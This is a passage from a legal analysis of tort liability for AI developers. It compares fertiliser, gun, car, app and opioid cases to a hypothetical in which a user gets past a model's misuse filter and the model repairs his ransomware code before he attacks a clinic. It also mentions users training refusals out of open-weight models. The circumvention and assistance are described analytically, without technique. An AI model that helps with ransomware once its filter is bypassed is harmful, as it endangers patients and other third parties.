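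Foreseeability matters more when the defendant could foresee a particular kind of crime in a particular place. In *Sharon P. v. Arman* (1999), a man sexually assaulted a woman in an underground garage in California. A bank in the same building had been robbed repeatedly, but the garage had no record of assaults. The state's supreme court held that the owner had no duty to provide security guards in the garage, because the robberies were a reason to expect another robbery but not a sexual assault.

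The victim's case is strongest when the defendant had reason to think that this person was dangerous. In *Parrilla v. King County* (2007), a bus driver in Washington State got off with the engine running and left a passenger who had been behaving bizarrely on board. The passenger drove the bus into other vehicles. The court let the claim go ahead, and Judge Dwyer wrote that people must guard against a foreseeable crime when their own act exposes someone to a "recognizable high degree of risk" of it.

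Judges can disagree about how foreseeable a crime was even when they agree on most of the facts. In a Supreme Court of Iowa (2013) case, a customer named Hoyt taunted another customer, Knapp, in a bar until the owner told Hoyt to leave. Someone then knocked Hoyt unconscious in the car park, and Knapp admitted hitting him. Four justices thought a jury could find the attack foreseeable, because the owner had worried about a fight and bars are known for them. The three dissenters pointed out that Knapp had sat quietly throughout, and they quoted the Restatement's comment that crime is much less likely than carelessness.

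A defendant can be careless without knowing who the criminal will be. Kowert describes a formula, associated with Judge Learned Hand, under which someone is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose a better filter would cost $3 million a year and prevent an expected four attacks a year, each doing $1 million of damage. A developer that leaves it out is careless under this formula, even though nobody could have named the attackers beforehand.

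### Why ordinary sales rarely reach a jury

In a no-duty ruling, a court decides as a matter of law that one class of people owes no duty to another. The most familiar example is the rule that people need not rescue strangers. Smith (2023) mentions four teenagers in Florida who filmed a man drowning and faced no liability for failing to help him.

Comment h to section 19 of the third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, explains why judges often dispose of claims about ordinary sales in this way. Some motorists will drive badly because they are looking at a roadside display, and some buyers of cars and guns will misuse them, but the comment treats putting up displays and selling such goods as normal commercial activities. It says it would be "troublesome simply to begin sending to juries" claims that a shop should have screened its customers, and that a judge should first consider the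 policy consequences for the whole category.

A ruling on duty has practical advantages over one on cause. The judge can make it on a motion to dismiss, before the seller has paid for discovery, and it covers similar sellers in later cases. Breach and scope of risk normally go to a jury, which hears about one sale and one injured person. Two juries could disagree about identical sales, and a knife shop would not know what it was allowed to do. But a no-duty ruling also protects careless sellers.

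American courts disagree about how freely judges should use this power. Steenson explains that the third Restatement leaves policy to the judge and foreseeability to the jury. Iowa has adopted that approach, and Hecht's opinion reserves no-duty rulings for exceptional classes of cases in which the judge can state the policy that justifies the ruling.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that this proposes a change to the law and doesn't accurately summarize it. They argue that under the Restatement's reasoning, someone who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable to anyone the friend hits. Courts have generally refused to hold co-signers and lenders liable for a borrower's bad driving. Even the Restatement's drafters acknowledged that when a thief takes a car with the keys left in it and injures someone, roughly twice as many jurisdictions bar a suit against the owner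 as allow one. Goldberg and Zipursky would normally require the victim to show that the defendant had a duty to protect her, based on a relationship with her or control over the wrongdoer. They make exceptions for defendants who took part in the wrong and for conduct that was dangerous whether or not anyone else misbehaved.

A New Hampshire court took a middle course in *Walls v. Oxford Management* (1993), a case about the sexual assault of a tenant, reproduced in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability*. The court described two principles that seem to conflict: landlords must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risks, but private persons have no general duty to protect others from crime. It held that landlords have no general duty to prevent attacks on tenants, but can be liable for a known defect, such as a broken lock, that foreseeably makes an attack more likely.

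Some of what a model does is like selling a kitchen knife. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending e-mail so efficient that a criminal can send malicious software to far more computers. A judge could reasonably hold that the model's developer has no duty to the people who receive the software. Ramakrishnan expects that courts will often need to limit developers' duties, partly to avoid discouraging useful abilities, but rejects as indefensible the view that developers should never be liable for enabling misuse.

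The clinic developer looks more like the landlord, because it runs the model on its own computers and can end a conversation or close an account. A shop can't control a knife it has sold. But the patient is a stranger to the developer, while landlords have a relationship with their tenants. A court that followed Goldberg and Zipursky might well dismiss her claim for that reason. A court that followed Iowa's approach would probably find a duty, because releasing the model created a risk, and let a jury consider the filter.

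### When the user defeats a safeguard

If the developer does owe the patient a duty, the man's free choice is a weak defence. The filter was meant to stop people using the model for crimes like his, so his crime is one of the risks that made a bad filter careless. The scope-of-risk rule would protect the developer if its only carelessness had been, for example, storing customers' card details insecurely, because the risk of an attack on a clinic is not what makes insecure storage careless.

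The developer might argue that it built the filter to prevent theft and extortion, not bodily injury. According to Hecht's opinion, there is no straightforward rule about how generally to describe a risk, and the jury chooses when more than one description is plausible. The patient would have the stronger argument, since disabling a clinic's computers obviously endangers its patients.

The developer has a stronger argument if the man deliberately got round the filter. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable, despite evidence that it knew what the factory was doing. The court said a maker need not design a product that is "impossible to abuse".

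Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals is in much the same position as that factory. The comparison is less convincing for a model the developer runs itself. The New York court judged the machine as it was when it left the maker's hands, but a hosted model stays with the developer. The gate was also meant to protect workers from accidents, whereas a misuse filter is meant to stop people who may try to get past it. The AI Security Institute found a weakness in every system it tested, so no developer can now call such attempts unforeseeable.

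Circumvention should therefore rarely count as superseding. If the filter was as good as reasonable care required and the man beat it anyway, the developer wins because it wasn't careless, like a landlord who fitted a sound lock that a burglar broke. If the filter was poor but he would have beaten a reasonable one too, the patient's claim fails on breach causation. If the filter was poor and a reasonable one would have stopped him, treating his success as a superseding cause would excuse the developer for the failure that made it careless.

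A user who circumvents a model's guardrails is still at fault, and Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes criminal offences for users who do so knowingly. Such a law would punish the man but would not settle whether the developer must compensate the patient. Kowert, discussing self-driving cars and other learning software, expected that a later wrongdoer's act would usually reduce an AI developer's share of the damages rather than remove its liability. That prediction fits the scope-of-risk rule but gives too little weight to no-duty rulings, which can end a case before the court considers how to divide the damages.

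### Dividing the damages

When more than one party is responsible, juries in most states assign each a percentage of the fault. In states with joint and several liability, the victim can recover everything from any one defendant, who may then try to recover the others' shares from them. A careless supplier therefore has to cover the criminal's share if the criminal is penniless or missing. In states with several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim goes without the part the criminal can't pay or can't be found to pay.

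Juries do divide fault between a careless business and a deliberate attacker, though the comparison is awkward. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California appeals court upheld a verdict that put 75 per cent of the fault on a man who had attacked a bar's customer, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the customer. In *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation* (1994), Louisiana's supreme court refused to divide fault this way when a tenant who had been raped by an intruder sued the landlord. It reasoned that a landlord should not be able to reduce its share by pointing to the attack it had a duty to prevent. Two years later, Louisiana's legislature required juries to include intentional wrongdoers when dividing fault.

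The American Law Institute's rules on apportionment (2000) are meant to address both concerns. The jury assigns each party a percentage of responsibility, but a defendant who failed to protect the victim from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share if the wrongdoer can't. In California, any defendant can be made to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

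Suppose the clinic's patient has $1.2 million in economic losses and $800,000 in pain and suffering. The jury puts 80 per cent of the fault on the man, who has no money, and 20 per cent on the developer.

| Rule | What the developer pays |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $2,000,000 |
| American Law Institute's rule for failing to guard against a deliberate wrong | $2,000,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $1,360,000 |
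| Several liability | $400,000 |

In England, each party liable for the same damage owes the claimant the full amount, and the court then divides it among them as it thinks just.

The clinic might also share the fault if it had ignored security updates or kept no backups. If it sued for its own losses, that carelessness would reduce its award. Under the Iowa statute that Hecht's opinion cites, a plaintiff who is more than half at fault recovers nothing.

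## How courts have ruled on guns, fertiliser, cars, medicines and apps

A judge deciding the clinic case would look for earlier suits against companies whose products criminals had used. Many of those suits failed, some before the plaintiffs could gather evidence. Others survived, including one against an aircraft maker over the attacks of 11 September 2001. The results depend partly on the state and the decade, and in several cases a legislature had already settled the main issue.

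### Fertiliser

In April 1995 a lorry bomb made with ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI, which they believed had made the ammonium nitrate. They alleged that ICI had sold an explosive grade of the chemical labelled as fertiliser, and that the industry knew of additives that would have prevented the bombing. They also alleged that ICI employees had attended a trade symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker described driving a lorry-load of ammonium nitrate into a town.

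Judge Russell (1996), in *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*, accepted the allegations as true and dismissed the case. Under Oklahoma law, a later act relieves the original actor of liability if it was independent of the original act, adequate by itself to cause the result, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell accepted that supplying the ammonium nitrate "may have made it easier" to carry out the bombing. But supplying it hadn't induced anyone to plan a bombing, so he treated the bombing as independent.

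Russell's ruling on adequacy is harder to accept. The victims had alleged that no other unrestricted substance would have given men with so little money and training a big enough blast. If so, the bombers' acts were not adequate by themselves in any ordinary sense. Russell answered that a crime can be adequate by itself even if someone else's product made it possible.

He conceded that ICI could have foreseen that somebody might build such a bomb somewhere in the United States, but he thought this too general to establish foreseeability, since the typical buyer was a farmer. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed in 1998. It reasoned in part that very few people could make such a complicated bomb. A model that helped novices through the complicated parts would weaken that reasoning.

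The owner of the World Trade Center brought a similar suit over the 1993 bombing there, which killed six people. Its complaint made an even stronger case that a precaution would have been cheap. In 1968 an inventor had patented a way of making ammonium nitrate non-detonable by mixing in another fertiliser at little extra cost, and the patent had been free for anyone to use since 1985. Several European countries had restricted the explosive kind. The complaint alleged that American manufacturers had helped to defeat bills that would have required a safer product.

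The Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal of this suit too. Judge Roth (1999), in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, gave several reasons, any of which might have been enough:

- The makers of a raw material that is not dangerous in itself have no duty to stop buyers turning it into something dangerous.
- Manufacturers have no duty to prevent a criminal misuse entirely foreign to the product's purpose.
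- The bombing was not "objectively foreseeable", because an accidental explosion 50 years earlier, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad made it only a remote possibility.
- The bombers' acts were a superseding cause.

The manufacturers also had no control over the fertiliser after they sold it. Roth rejected a separate claim that they should have warned dealers to ask buyers what it was for, partly because bombers who had gone to such trouble would probably have got round the warning. The clinic developer would make the same argument, which is about breach causation, against a claim that it should have built a better filter.

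Roth also relied on a New York case, *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), in which someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop's shelves. A safer form of the drug existed and a poisoner had done the same thing four years earlier, but the court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design against tampering. So under New York law, a manufacturer may have no duty to guard against a crime even if the crime is foreseeable.

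Judge Hoeveler, one of the panel's three members, agreed with the result but wrote that its value as a precedent rested on a "slender and temporal reed", the unforeseeability of the crime. He thought that with more experience of such attacks, manufacturers that failed to use available safeguards might acquire new duties. He was right that foreseeability changes over time, but the rulings on duty would still be an obstacle for a later victim, because some of them didn't depend on foreseeability.

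### Guns and the federal immunity statute

Gun makers could not plausibly argue that gun crime was unforeseeable, so they needed a different defence. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, relatives of people killed with handguns and one survivor, Steven Fox, argued that manufacturers had carelessly let their guns reach an illegal market and should supervise dealers more closely. In 1999 a federal jury found 15 of 25 manufacturers negligent and awarded Fox damages against three of them.

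The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers had owed the victims a duty. In 2001 it answered unanimously that they had not. It explained that a duty to control someone else's conduct usually comes from a relationship that puts the defendant "in the best position to protect against the risk of harm". A wholesaler, a dealer, several lawful owners and a thief might come between a manufacturer and a shooting. No one had shown, either, that the gun that wounded Fox, which the police never recovered, came from a dealer the manufacturers could have cut off. The federal court then threw out the verdict. The New York judges left open the possibility of a duty in a case with better evidence, such as proof that a manufacturer knew which dealers were supplying criminals.

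In *Merrill v. Navegar*, also decided in 2001, the California Supreme Court relied on a statute instead. In 1993, a gunman had killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building, using two semi-automatic pistols made by Navegar. The victims said that Navegar, which had advertised the gun's resistance to fingerprints, should never have sold such a weapon to the public. But a 1983 California statute barred courts from finding a gun defective on the ground that its risks outweighed its benefits, and the court held that the victims' negligence claim rested on the same argument. It also found no evidence that the gunman had seen the advertising. California repealed the statute in 2002.

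Congress made the repeal much less useful to victims by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) in 2005. PLCAA bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition for harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. It applies in state as well as federal courts, and its exceptions are narrow:

- The seller supplied a gun to a person it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously, or was negligent because it broke a safety statute.
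- The maker or seller knowingly broke a law applicable to selling or marketing guns, and this was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception.
- The seller has a criminal conviction for knowingly transferring a gun for use in a violent or drug-trafficking crime.
- The gun was defective and caused injury in normal or foreseeable use. This exception does not help most victims of crime, because PLCAA treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the only proximate cause.
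- The maker or seller broke a contract or warranty.
- The US Attorney General is enforcing federal gun laws.

A teacher who survived the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School and the families of nine people killed there used the predicate exception in *Soto v. Bushmaster*. The gunman's mother had lawfully bought the rifle he used. The plaintiffs argued that the rifle's maker had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by marketing a military-style weapon to civilians for offensive, combat-like missions.

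In 2019 Connecticut's supreme court allowed this claim by four votes to three. The majority held that a general consumer protection statute could count as a law applicable to marketing guns. It rejected the families' other main theory, that selling such rifles to civilians was itself like handing a gun to a dangerous person. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2022 the insurers of Remington, Bushmaster's bankrupt owner, settled for $73 million, so the families never had to prove that the advertising had influenced the gunman. The Connecticut judges had warned that proving this would be difficult.

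Mexico relied on the same exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. It lost in the US Supreme Court in 2025 because its complaint did not plausibly allege that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales.

### Cockpit doors, ignition locks and a speed filter

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some victims' families sued Boeing, which had made the planes that hit the Pentagon and crashed in Pennsylvania. They argued that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors that hijackers could not easily break open. Boeing replied that nobody could have foreseen hijackers using airliners as weapons, and that the hijackers alone had caused the deaths.

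In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss families' claims that Boeing's cockpit doors were defective. Hijackers had seized many planes before, and suicide bombings were common, so he could not say as a matter of law that a crash was unforeseeable, even though no one had previously combined the two. The families' cases ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether the doors were defective.

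Hellerstein described the risk more generally than Roth described the risk of fertiliser bombs. If Hellerstein had required an earlier attack closely resembling this one, Boeing would have won. If Roth had counted every terrorist bombing in which the bombers made their own explosives, the fertiliser makers might have lost on foreseeability. Judges have a good deal of freedom in how generally they describe a risk, so a developer's lawyers would describe the clinic attack in as much detail as possible.

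The Kia and Hyundai cases involve a more ordinary crime, car theft. Many of the companies' cars lacked an immobiliser, an electronic device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research group, only 26 per cent of Hyundai's and Kia's 2015 models had one as standard, compared with 96 per cent of other makers' models. Around 2021 and 2022, videos spread online showing how to start the unprotected cars with a USB cable. By February 2023, federal road-safety officials had linked the resulting thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

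Cities sued the two companies for the cost of the thefts and the reckless driving that followed. In November 2023 Judge James Selna, who was handling the combined federal cases in California, allowed most of their claims to continue. The companies argued that thieves and the people who posted the videos were responsible, but the judge declined to treat their crimes as a superseding cause at that stage. Car owners had already reached a separate class settlement. In December 2025 the companies also settled with 35 state attorneys general and agreed to fit immobilisers to future cars sold in the United States.

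Victims of two car crashes accused Snap, the company behind Snapchat, of encouraging misuse, which neither Boeing nor the carmakers had done. Snapchat's "speed filter" let users add their current speed to photos of themselves. *Lemmon v. Snap* concerned a 2017 crash in Wisconsin that killed two teenagers and a 20-year-old when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Their parents said that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this.

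A trial judge dismissed the parents' suit under section 230, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating online services as the publishers of what other people post. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed, because the parents' complaint concerned a feature Snap had designed, not anything a user had posted. The court did not decide whether Snap had been negligent.

Georgia's supreme court went further in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022). A driver allegedly using the filter at more than 100 miles an hour had hit Wentworth Maynard's car and left him with permanent brain damage. The supreme court rejected the lower court's holding that a manufacturer never has a duty to design against a third party's deliberate misuse. Under Georgia law, it held, a manufacturer must take reasonable care to reduce foreseeable risks from its designs, and the Maynards had alleged that Snap knew drivers were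 speeding to use the filter. The ruling covered only duty and left proximate cause to the lower court. Snap removed the filter in 2021.

*Maynard* is a better precedent for the clinic's patient than *Lemmon* because Maynard, like her, was a stranger who had never agreed to use the product. But the driver who hurt him was reckless and did not intend to harm him. A judge could decide that a company must anticipate reckless users but not those who intend harm, such as murderers or extortionists.

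### The opioid distributors

*City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen* concerns companies that saw their customers' orders month after month. Huntington and the surrounding Cabell County, in West Virginia, sued the three largest American drug distributors in 2017. By then, more than one in ten of the city and county's nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted to opioids. The claim was public nuisance, a tort covering unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as public health.

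A distributor buys opioids from manufacturers and ships them to pharmacies. Federal regulations under the Controlled Substances Act require it to identify and report suspicious orders, including unusually large or frequent ones. Each distributor therefore set a monthly limit for every pharmacy and held orders above it for review. According to Judge Keenan (2025) in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation*, AmerisourceBergen set the limit at three times a pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months. If the company updated the limit every month, a pharmacy could have increased its orders by 20 per cent a month, to almost nine times their original size in a year, without reaching the limit.

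Distributors also raised the limits, often when a pharmacy was about to exceed one. At McKesson, some employees described the increases as "almost automatic". An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so that the pharmacies could ask for higher ones and avoid reports to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders over the limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

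After a trial, Judge David Faber ruled for the opioid distributors in 2022. The Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled drug could create a public nuisance under state law, but that court declined to answer in May 2025, Dechert reports. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit answered the question itself, holding that oversupplying opioids could be a public nuisance. It also held that Faber had misunderstood the distributors' federal duties, which included not shipping suspicious orders. Because this error had affected his findings on their conduct and on proximate cause, the court sent the case back to him.

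Alexander (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, objects that federal courts should not extend state law without guidance from the state's own judges. He adds that, according to the third Restatement, public nuisance is a poor fit for harm caused by products. His objection has some force, since other courts have refused to treat opioid sales as a nuisance, but he criticises the use of public nuisance, not the finding that distributors had to stop suspicious orders.

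In November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again. He found that most doctors had prescribed in good faith, under medical standards that then favoured more opioids (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). Distributors received bulk orders from pharmacies and never saw individual prescriptions, and he asked how filling such orders could be unreasonable. He held that the local governments had relied only on the volume of opioids, and concluded that they had not proved a nuisance (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*).

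In December 2026 two of the distributors, Cardinal Health and McKesson, agreed to a proposed $38 million settlement, which still needed final approval. The appeal continues against AmerisourceBergen. The local governments' lawyer said Faber had told them he would award $320 million if the appeals court reversed him (Jenkins, 2026, *Huntington-Cabell reach proposed settlement with 2 of Big 3 opioid distributors*). Although the three distributors won in this court, they had agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle thousands of suits by state and local governments elsewhere in the country (Carrier Management, 2025).

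### What explains the results

| Case | Misuse or harm | Result | What it turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaines-Tabb* (1998) | Fertiliser bomb | Dismissed | Proximate cause |
| *Arcadian* (1999) | Fertiliser bomb | Dismissed | Duty and proximate cause |
| *Hamilton* (2001) | Handgun shootings | Verdict for victim overturned | Duty |
| *Merrill* (2001) | Mass shooting | Maker won without trial | State statute |
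| *September 11* (2003) | Hijacking | Allowed to proceed | Duty and proximate cause |
| *Soto* (2019) | School shooting | One claim allowed | Exception to PLCAA |
| *Lemmon* (2021) | Speeding | Allowed to proceed | Section 230 did not apply |
| *Maynard* (2022) | Speeding | Allowed to proceed | Duty |
| Kia and Hyundai (2023) | Car theft | Most claims allowed | Duty and proximate cause |
| *City of Huntington* (2026) | Opioid oversupply | Distributors won; appeal continues | Reasonableness of their conduct |

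Ten cases under the laws of different states can't prove much, and companies often settle the claims they expect to lose. The five results here that favoured victims were rulings that let a claim continue, not final judgments that the company was liable. Still, the cases are useful for testing some common explanations.

The availability of a cheap safeguard does not predict the result well on its own, because a court that finds the defendant owed no duty does not weigh the cost of precautions. The World Trade Center's owner described a fertiliser additive that cost almost nothing, but lost before trial. The cities suing Kia and Hyundai also described a cheap device, and the court allowed most of their claims to proceed.

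How often the misuse happens explains more of the rulings. People steal cars and drive too fast every day, and hijackings were familiar by 2001, while bombings with fertiliser were rare in the United States. But frequency doesn't explain why the gun makers won, since people also shoot each other every day. In *Hamilton*, the plaintiffs lost because the manufacturers were too far removed from the shooter and there was a lack of evidence that better supervision of dealers would have kept the gun from him.

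Distance doesn't explain everything either. Boeing and the carmakers had no relationship with the hijackers or thieves, and they had no more control over a plane or car after selling it than a fertiliser company has over a sack it has sold. But their products included a part meant to keep the wrong people out. A cockpit door that gives way to an intruder fails at that purpose, as does an ignition that anyone can start with a cable, whereas ammonium nitrate still works as fertiliser even if it can explode after someone adds other ingredients. This difference fits the scope-of-risk rule, because the danger of intruders is the reason for making the door strong, and it probably explains more of the results than any other single factor.

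That explanation doesn't account for Snap, whose speed filter was not a safeguard. The victims alleged that the filter's design encouraged the misuse, and this seems to have mattered a great deal in Georgia. A company that gives people a reason to speed can't easily defend itself by arguing that they chose to. The Sandy Hook families made a similar allegation about gun advertising, although they needed a statutory exception before a court would consider it.

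Judges also consider a product's social value, often under the heading of fairness or policy. People need cars and aeroplanes as well as fertiliser and opioids, so the value of the whole product can't explain why the car and aeroplane suits went ahead. A better test is how much of that value the missing safeguard would have removed. An immobiliser takes nothing away from an honest driver, and Snapchat is nearly as useful without a speed filter. *Arcadian* is hard to defend on this test, because the additive was itself a fertiliser. The opioid case is easier to defend, since tighter limits might have left some patients without pain relief.

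Legislation can override all these factors. PLCAA bars most suits against the gun industry, even when a victim could prove a duty, a breach and causation. The Controlled Substances Act, by contrast, requires drug distributors to look for suspicious orders, and without it they would have had a much better argument for ignoring them. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that vaccine makers, rocket companies and internet platforms have all benefited from special limits on liability. That supports leaving exemptions to legislatures, which can attach conditions to them, but it doesn't settle what a court should do when the legislature hasn't addressed the issue.

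### Where a model developer fits

The clinic developer would rely mainly on *Arcadian*. The developer would argue that a general-purpose model is useful and harmless in most people's hands, and that the man turned its output into a weapon by combining it with other things, as the bombers did with fertiliser. It would add that extortion has nothing to do with the model's purpose. His victims are also strangers to the company, and there could be a great many of them, which worried the judges in *Hamilton*.

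The raw-material argument works better for some kinds of help than others. The model fixed the man's own ransomware code, whereas the fertiliser companies sold identical pellets to everyone and played no part in assembling the bomb. If he had only asked how computer networks operate and worked out the attack himself, the model's explanation would have been like the fertiliser. In her opinion, Roth recognised an exception for a supplier that substantially takes part in designing the final product, though the cases she had in mind involved human engineers working with a customer.

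The developer's control also supports the patient's case, since it could have cut the man off at any point during the attack. No manufacturer in the fertiliser or gun cases could do anything similar. Even under *Hamilton*, which otherwise helps the developer, a duty can arise from a relationship that puts the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm. The man was the developer's own customer, with no wholesaler or dealer in between.

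The misuse filter has a similar purpose to the cockpit door and the immobiliser, and a developer that has built one can hardly claim that it didn't foresee crime. But a filter is less reliable than a lock and hinders honest users more. A security researcher may need the same help with the same code as the man did, so a filter strict enough to stop him might also block the researcher. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it takes account of the benefits that risky technology brings to society. In the clinic case, a jury would have to weigh the attacks a better filter would have prevented against the legitimate work it would have blocked, whereas the carmakers can point to no comparable loss from immobilisers.

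There is no sign that the clinic developer encouraged extortion, so the patient can use the Snap cases only to argue that the developer owed a duty. The cases would be more useful to a plaintiff if a company had advertised its model as uncensored or designed it to praise users for increasingly dangerous requests. *Lemmon* also suggests that section 230 would be a weak defence. The statute protects services from liability for information someone else provides, but the patient is complaining about the developer's own filter and text its own model produced.

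The opioid case is the closest comparison for a developer that monitors accounts. A distributor that raised a pharmacy's limit whenever it was about to be reached is like a developer that loosens its filter for a customer who keeps triggering it. Both can also miss a customer who gradually becomes more dangerous if they judge each customer by its own past behaviour. However, the distributors' duty came largely from federal drug law, and no similar federal statute requires AI developers to refuse suspicious requests. The developer also sees more than the distributors did. Faber excused them partly because they received bulk orders and never saw the prescriptions, but the clinic developer's systems processed every message the man wrote.

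These arguments would probably get the patient past a motion to dismiss in Georgia, and she would have a reasonable chance in California. The outcome is harder to predict in New York, because *Elsroth* and *Robinson* protect manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable tampering.

The patient would have a much weaker case if the man had used an open-weight model, because its developer gives up control on release, as the fertiliser makers did on sale. She could reply that the developer, unlike a fertiliser maker, could have kept control by selling access to the model without releasing its weights. No court in these ten cases had to decide whether giving up control was itself careless.

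## Suppliers who knew, and instructions as a form of help

The fertiliser companies knew that someone might build a bomb, but the bombers never told them their plans. The man who attacked the clinic pasted his ransomware into the developer's system and asked what was wrong with it. If the developer knew what the man was doing, the patient may be able to accuse it of something worse than carelessness.

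Most suppliers know only that some of their customers will commit crimes. This knowledge can be a reason to design a product more safely, as Georgia's supreme court held about Snapchat's speed filter, but it rarely makes an ordinary sale wrongful. A supplier's position is weaker if it knows that a particular customer is dangerous and weaker still if it knowingly helps him commit a wrong, and it has almost no defence if it wants him to succeed.

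### A warning about one customer

In June 2012 Janet Delana called a gun shop in Missouri and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had a severe mental illness. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and within hours she shot and killed her father. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), Missouri's supreme court allowed Delana to sue for negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The shop settled for $2.2 million.

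The plaintiff in such a case doesn't have to prove that the supplier wanted the harm or felt sure it would happen. The supplier also can't easily blame the customer, because the danger the customer posed made the sale careless. The patient would have a similar claim if the man's sister had written to the clinic developer about his plans, or if the developer had suspended him for asking about ransomware and then let him back.

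She would face the technical objection that negligent entrustment traditionally covers physical things such as guns and cars, while the man only had access to a service. Courts in some states also apply it only to owners who lend a thing and could take it back. That limit protects shops but wouldn't protect a developer that can close an account. A judge unwilling to extend the tort to software could reach the same result through ordinary negligence, as the Washington court did when a driver left a bus running with a passenger aboard who had been behaving bizarrely.

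### Knowingly helping

Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving substantial help to another person's wrong. American courts often take the elements from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a doctor's widow sued the partner of the burglar who had killed him. The partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept the burglar's books and helped turn stolen goods into money. She was not at the scene, but the court held her liable for the death, because violence is a foreseeable result of burglary. Under *Halberstam*, the plaintiff must show that:

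1. the person whom the defendant helped committed a wrong that caused an injury;
2. the defendant was generally aware, when giving the help, of playing a part in something unlawful; and
3. the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

To decide whether help was substantial, the court looked at the kind of wrong, how much the defendant helped and for how long, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind.

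Proving all this is hard, but doing so would remove several of the patient's other obstacles. A company that knowingly joins in a crime can't call the crime a superseding cause, and it generally owes the full damages even in states that otherwise divide them. The company would also find it harder to argue that the man could have got the same help elsewhere. In *State v. Tally* (1894), an Alabama judge knew that his wife's brothers were hunting a man they meant to kill, and he stopped a telegram that would have warned their target. The state's supreme court held that this made Tally an accomplice if it had deprived the victim of even one chance of survival, whether or not he would have used it. Tort law is a little more demanding, because the help must be a substantial factor in causing the harm.

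### Why Twitter, the gun makers and Cox won

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub by a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS, who killed 39 people. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts, and that the companies had known this and done too little about it. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used any of the platforms.

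The Court unanimously held that the complaint failed. It accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in what ISIS did, which satisfied the second *Halberstam* element. But their algorithms had treated ISIS's posts like everyone else's, and the family mainly objected that the companies had failed to remove the posts. The Court was reluctant to treat inaction as help, and the family could not identify a duty to cut off customers who used a communication service for crime. The family's theory would also have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere.

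Other parts of the opinion are more useful to the clinic's patient. Justice Thomas explained that courts weigh knowledge and help together, so a plaintiff whose attacker received very direct help needs less proof of what the helper knew. He also listed "advising" among the ways of taking part in a crime, and he left open claims against companies that provide a routine service in an unusual way or sell especially dangerous goods. His example was *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a company mailed an illicit operation far more morphine than any normal buyer would need.

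Mexico had made similar allegations in 2021, when it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) explains, Mexico had to show that the companies had broken a gun law themselves to get around PLCAA, the gun industry's immunity statute. Its only theory was that the companies had aided and abetted dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. Mexico alleged that they knew which dealers these were and kept supplying them, declined to police their distribution networks, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels.

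In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the gun makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that they had assisted, and its complaint alleged that they sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms. The Court described their failure to supervise dealers as indifference rather than help. It also gave no weight to the gun makers' designs and marketing, because guns with Spanish names appeal to many law-abiding buyers too.

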